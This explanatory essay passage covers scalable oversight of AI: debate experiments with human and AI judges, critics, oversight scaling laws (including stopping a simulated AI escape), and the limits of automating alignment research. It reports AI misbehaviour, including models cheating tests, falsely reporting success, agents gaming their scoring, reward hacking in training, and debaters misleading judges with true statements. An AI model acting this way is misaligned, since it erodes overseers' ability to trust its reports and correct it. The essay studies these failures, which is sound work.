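In the basic version, 41.3% of judges chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% after it. When one adviser argued alone, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time when choosing between two statements is wrong in about 42 cases out of 100, compared with 50 for a coin flip. Such a verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. It would raise an investor's probability from 50% to just under 58%, which is below the 60% needed to buy the bonds in the earlier example.

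The percentages fit 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, which gives the final score of 57.6% a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%. The debate group also started well below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised its score by nearly nine points. The 16-point rise is statistically significant, but the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

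When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not help. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. An investor who waited for that much confidence would usually get no answer.

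### AI judges and their critics

AI judges could make debate much cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been random variation, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models probably knew the facts already and had little to gain. The small model may have been too weak to judge the arguments, since it ended up slightly below chance.

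In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at what an AI judge needs. A strong model attempted programming or logic problems, and an equally strong critic wrote whether it agreed with each solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, compared with letting the first model defend its solution alone. It made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of repeating them. In one of the pairings where it didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without the critic, but in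 only 16% to 31% with it.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. One critique provided almost all of it, and further rounds of argument added little. A user who wants help with a single answer may therefore do as well by asking a capable second model for its best objection and testing that objection as by running a full debate. But five pairings are too few to separate the critic's advantage from other differences between the models, and all the problems had answers that a computer could check.

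Debate may matter more in training. A model that learns from an AI judge's verdicts can discover answers that the judge wrongly accepts (reward hacking). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge became worse at recognising correct answers during training, and the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

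With a critic trained at the same time, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later fall in accuracy may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic could also win unfairly, because the judge favoured long answers. In early trials its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though some valid objections need more space.

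Mistaken verdicts can also do lasting damage in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some problems each mistaken verdict can cause several mistakes by the model that learns from it. It also describes a case in which two opposing debaters never learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters learn them after a few mistakes.

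### When the debaters are much more capable

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose a deceptive opponent. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games out of eleven.

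| Game | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the impostor in a game of Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge did barely better than chance, because picking a side at random wins half of all debates. A random player almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with theirs. The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where each model supervises a slightly stronger one, and they fall further as the gap widens.

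In the debate results for one set of questions, stronger models were better judges but no better at deceiving judges. This is encouraging because it means improving the judge could help. The figures come from fitting lines to the results of older models that had been told to deceive, so they are at best a rough guide to current systems.

The experiments suggest that debate helps when the debaters know more than the judge and can reduce their dispute to something the judge can settle. The experiments with hidden texts met both conditions, and so did Elasky's successful pairings. Judges who already knew the facts had little to gain, and very weak judges couldn't settle what was left in dispute. The debate about company A also meets both conditions, because the investor didn't know about the unused credit line and could look it up.

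### True statements that mislead

A debater can mislead a judge without making a false statement. The claim that company A had the least long-term debt was true, but it suggested that A had little to repay. Barnes and Christiano address this by letting debaters dispute whether a set of answers supports the conclusion, as well as whether each answer is right. The opponent disputed the support for the conclusion by bringing up the debt due within a year.

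*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that this doesn't protect the judge's other beliefs. A debater can usually win in several ways, and can choose the one that also serves some other aim. For example, a model could win the debate about A and B with accurate arguments that keep mentioning a lawsuit against company C. The investor would reach the right verdict on A and B but might end up too worried about C. The opponent would have no reason to correct this, because that wouldn't help it win.

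In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model, a debater shades its estimates by too little for a challenge to succeed. The information it can slip to the judge this way grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds. The check limits the strategy they studied, but they haven't tested it on people, and it wouldn't catch a debater that gave only exact estimates and misled the judge through its choice of what to mention.

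## Analysis that has no agreed test of correctness

In the debate over company A, the two models narrowed their dispute to one figure that the investor could look up. If they had disagreed about how much weight to give a possible fall in sales, the filing would not have settled it. The same difficulty arises in choosing a strategy, forecasting a one-time event, developing a new theory and judging whether a system is safe. The dilemma is strongest for such work because often nobody can verify the answer, with or without help.

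### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, distinguished between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in 2024. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds on this distinction. Under its definitions, a task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree, as with deciding what a research paper implies.

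Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Systematic flaws matter because asking more people doesn't remove them. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading question lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and a larger panel would be wrong even more often.

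Experts can share such a flaw for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

The investor's brief contains an example of each kind of task. Copying the nine figures is crisp, and judging whether the brief is clearly written is fuzzy but easy. Deciding which company is soundest is fuzzy and, for most investors, probably hard to supervise.

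Waiting for the outcome is only a limited check on an analysis. If one model gives a merger an 80% chance of going ahead and another gives it 60%, and it does go ahead, that outcome is only 1.3 times as probable under the first forecast as under the second. Scoring hundreds of forecasts would show which model is better overall, but a unique event may be unlike any of them. Judging a strategy by its outcome is as hard as judging whether a merger caused a fall in sales, because in both cases nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

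### Safety research that AI does for its successors

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI agents take over more and more alignment research. Each generation of agents would help people study the next one and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, people would deploy the new agent, which would then help assess its successor.

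Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming themselves, but still think the agents' assessments could be convincing and catastrophically wrong. Nobody can safely test a very powerful system by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and no measurement corrects it before deployment.

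Review also leaves behind the errors that reviewers are worst at finding. Suppose an agent's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They miss 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, so the share of errors that are subtle rises from a fifth before review to more than two-thirds after it.

Training on the reviewers' verdicts can make this harder to notice. If the agent stops making obvious errors but still makes the same 20 subtle ones, reviewers will catch two errors instead of 74. The agent will seem almost perfect, but reviewers will still miss 18 errors, down from 26. That number could even rise through reward hacking, if the agent learns which mistakes reviewers accept. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* considers this the main problem with handing alignment research to AI.

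*Training AI to do alignment research* calls a related objection "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an agent that learns from their judgements may learn their mistakes.

Human research also contains errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's errors may be harder to find. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and may eventually use concepts that no reviewer understands.

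Current models show some evidence of such problems, though mostly of kinds that people can still catch. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on programming tasks that were impossible to complete. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on impossible tasks. These figures show that models can produce misleading work without a long-term plan to deceive, but they don't measure how often subtle errors escape review.

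Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), adds that reviewers have less reason to expect good practice from an AI than from a colleague, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

### Ten correct papers and one wrong assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every piece of research behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, one mistake in the theory could undermine them all.

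Suppose each paper describes a test that an honest agent always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a scheming agent's chance of passing any one test is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 55%, which each paper correctly reports.

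The new agent passes all ten tests. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance it was scheming, and who treats the papers as independent, will calculate that a scheming agent had a 0.55^10 chance of passing them all, or about 0.25%. The reader's estimate that the agent is scheming then also falls to about 0.25%.

But the true chance that a scheming agent passes all ten tests is 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 10.1%. The estimate should therefore be 0.101/1.101, or 9.2%, about 36 times as high.

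| Papers reporting a pass | Estimated chance of scheming if treated as independent | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 30 | about 1 in 60 million | 9.1% |

After ten papers, further papers based on the same theory are almost worthless. One study that reduced the chance of the theory being wrong from 10% to 1% would help far more, lowering the estimated chance of error to about 1.1%. An investor with ten favourable reports on a company faces the same problem if they all rely on the company's own sales forecast.

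This example is easy to correct because it has one shared assumption with a known chance of being wrong. Real evidence may also share training data, methods and reviewers. Checking the papers in pairs isn't always enough, because three results can be linked even when every pair is independent. For example, if you flip two fair coins, knowing whether they match doesn't help you predict how either one landed, but if you also know how one landed, you can work out the other.

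Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) can use networks of probabilities to map such links once people have noticed them. Relying on only a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but someone would have to choose them. If an AI agent chooses them, the reader has to trust its judgement about which evidence matters.

### When a failed test does the damage

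Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. This works less well where experiments are hard to interpret, as in psychology, and it may not work at all where failure is catastrophic.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. For example, giving a drug to patients tests it directly but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the body.

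For many commercial tasks, a company can test an AI more directly in steps. It could have the AI manage a simulated investment portfolio, then a real one, and finally parts of a business. Each step risks more money, but the company can usually survive a mistake and learn from it. Someone trying to make AI more capable can likewise test an uncertain research idea by training a model and measuring its performance.

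Alignment researchers can run safe tests, but the most direct test would be to deploy a superhuman system and see whether it causes a disaster. If it does, they may not be able to correct the mistake. Most business decisions are far less dangerous, but a company bankrupted by a merger also learns of its mistake too late to correct it.

### Yudkowsky's argument against checkable plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the second horn of the dilemma by arguing that any AI plan people can fully check will be too weak to protect them from other dangerous AI systems.

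Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thinks the first developers to build safe AGI would need it to carry out a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His deliberately extreme example is destroying every graphics processor, the type of chip that AI systems run on.

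If people can't already carry out such an act, an AI that can must know something they don't. It will consider options they would miss, and its plan will work through parts of the world they don't fully understand, so they can't work out all the plan's consequences themselves. If they could, Yudkowsky argues, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable".

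He compares this with showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because the machine depends on physics they had never learned.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took far less effort to check than to produce. But Yudkowsky's argument is about actions in the world, and Lean's kernel couldn't show that a plan to destroy every graphics processor would harm nobody.

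A weaker step in Yudkowsky's argument is the inference that people who can't foresee every consequence of a plan also can't check enough of them. The person from the thirteenth century could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. That would be a good reason to use it, though it wouldn't reveal a slow leak of toxic gas. The argument is strongest when one unforeseen effect could be fatal, nobody can test the plan safely, and the AI may be trying to deceive its users.

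In a reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano said the argument was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is "much, much easier than generation" in nearly every field of research and development. He also rejected the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act, arguing that safe AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by contributing to alignment research and demonstrating the risks of unsafe systems.

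Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he thought they could learn from earlier experiments and failures. He worried that companies could build useful products without solving alignment, so they might not have to face the problem until it was too late.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces much of the dispute to how fast each man expects AI to improve. If progress is gradual, people can use systems they partly understand to help check slightly better ones. If it comes in sudden jumps, they may have little time to do this before they face a system whose work they can't check.

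### Can people delegate research they can only partly evaluate?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth uses household goods to explain why he doubts that people can delegate alignment research to AI. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw that made his life worse and he would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

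Wentworth expects AI research to have flaws that people don't notice or connect with the problems they cause, because those who commission the research won't know which questions to ask. Similarly, a person at a badly arranged desk may tilt their neck towards the screen without noticing, and when it hurts hours later, they may not connect the pain with the desk.

Even when a whole project has a clear test, the result may not show who made a mistake. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. If each worker has a 1% chance of making a faulty part, the product fails 63% of the time. But a failure raises the chance that any particular worker was at fault only from 1% to 1.6%.

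Christiano's side has strong examples too. He said that it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one. It is also much easier to confirm that general relativity explains known observations than to invent the theory, and much easier to test a new processor than to build it. Other critics of Wentworth pointed out that a buyer can tell whether a chair is comfortable or a bottle leaks without being able to make either, and that people would be much worse off if they made everything themselves.

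Wentworth replied that people can delegate work on the properties they can easily check, so the remaining difficulty is in the others. If safety depends on even one property that nobody can check, such as whether an AI is strategically deceiving its developers, checking all the others isn't enough.

Experts can also miss flaws in work they know how to check. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before someone found the mistake. This supports Wentworth's concern about subtle flaws, but also Christiano's point that people can often recognise a flaw once someone points it out.

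Their strongest examples concern different standards. A flawed chair is worth buying if it is better than having no chair, but a safety assessment may have to be free of every serious error. Christiano's examples show that people gain a lot from work they can only partly evaluate, but not that such work is safe to rely on when one hidden flaw would be disastrous. For most business research, the first standard is closer to what the user needs.

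### Automated researchers with something to measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on ten alignment failures that already had measures of success. The failures included deception, sycophancy, invented facts and following hidden instructions in a document.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had fallen significantly.

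The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The improvements persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all the conversations that another AI conducted to provoke bad behaviour.

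For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage because they could learn from each attempt and submit the best of roughly 150 methods, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest between people and AI.

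The agents also tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but the monitor could have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 agents spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Their best method used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agents had worked to improve their score on the same kind of audit, so the result is weaker evidence that the improvement would carry over to other situations.

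The study shows that AI agents can already do useful alignment research when people have decided what to measure, but not that they can make that decision themselves or judge whether good scores mean that a model is safe. When agents worked to improve only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The choice of benchmarks therefore mattered even here, and there is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed.

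### From easy tasks to hard ones

One hope is that a model trained on tasks people can check will also do well on tasks they can't. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. Both tasks require understanding how models behave.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that the training can be no better than the tests it uses. If existing tests don't measure honesty properly, a model could learn to predict their results without learning how to measure honesty. Models already do well at writing, a fuzzy task, but people can usually recognise good writing and reward it. That success is therefore weak evidence that training will carry over to tasks people judge badly.

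Researchers could test methods for training and overseeing a model on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't. They could train the model on easy problems, have non-experts oversee it on hard ones, and then ask experts to mark the results. They could also use research completed after the model's training data ended. But each test needs a known answer, so it can't show whether any improvement would continue on questions that no expert can answer.

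In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team had spent much of 2025 on them. He was still optimistic, because many parts of alignment research have measurable results and people can understand research done by an AI at about their own level. Carlsmith similarly suggests automating experimental research first, then using it to develop and test better ways to evaluate the rest. This could make more tasks checkable, but someone would still have to decide whether the new methods work on the hardest ones.

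High benchmark scores may give a false impression of progress on fuzzy tasks, since popular benchmarks tend to be easy to score, as Wei noted. *Benchmarking real work* adds that models seem to do worse on work that people grade by hand, though this evidence is anecdotal.

### Testing what can be observed

An investor who can't check a judgement directly can test its predictions. For example, if company A is sound, it should make its debt payments, keep its bank's support and generate enough cash. The investor can write down these predictions with dates and compare them with what happens.

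A failed prediction is often stronger evidence than a successful one. Suppose a sound company makes its next payment 99% of the time and a shaky one 90% of the time. A payment raises the odds that the company is sound by a factor of only 1.1, while a missed payment raises the odds that it is shaky by a factor of 10. But an investor may already have lost money by the time the company misses a payment, and several good years may not show how it would cope with a recession.

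### Checking the parts and asking for objections

After checking what can be checked against the filings, the investor can work out how far an uncertain assumption would have to change to reverse the ranking. If company A ranks first unless its chance of losing its bank's support is above 20%, the investor only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 20%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. That is still a judgement, and the calculation may leave out another important risk.

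Judgements can also be hard to separate from the work around them. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides which results to plot and which oddities to mention. A commenter told Leike that such decisions occur throughout the research process, so people couldn't check them all. Leike replied that most of them don't matter much, which may be true, but a reviewer has to know which ones do.

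Leike also suggests having models try many ideas and repeat the experiments that give interesting results. Repeating an experiment can catch a lucky result, but not a mistaken interpretation that comes up every time. For example, Wentworth found published estimates of about 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. He thinks the shorter figure measures how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. If he's right, repeating that experiment would give the same figure without revealing the mistake.

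A model could still help by suggesting that the experiment measured the wrong thing. Carlsmith replied that people could test the suggestion, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The suggestion is then only a lead, like an objection to company A that the investor checks in the filings.

Wentworth's answer was that the user still can't easily check a claim that nothing is missing. The investor could estimate how much the model misses by giving it filings that companies made before they defaulted, and counting how often its list of risks includes the actual cause. The defaults would have to have happened after the model's training data ends. Even a good result wouldn't show whether the model would identify a new kind of risk.
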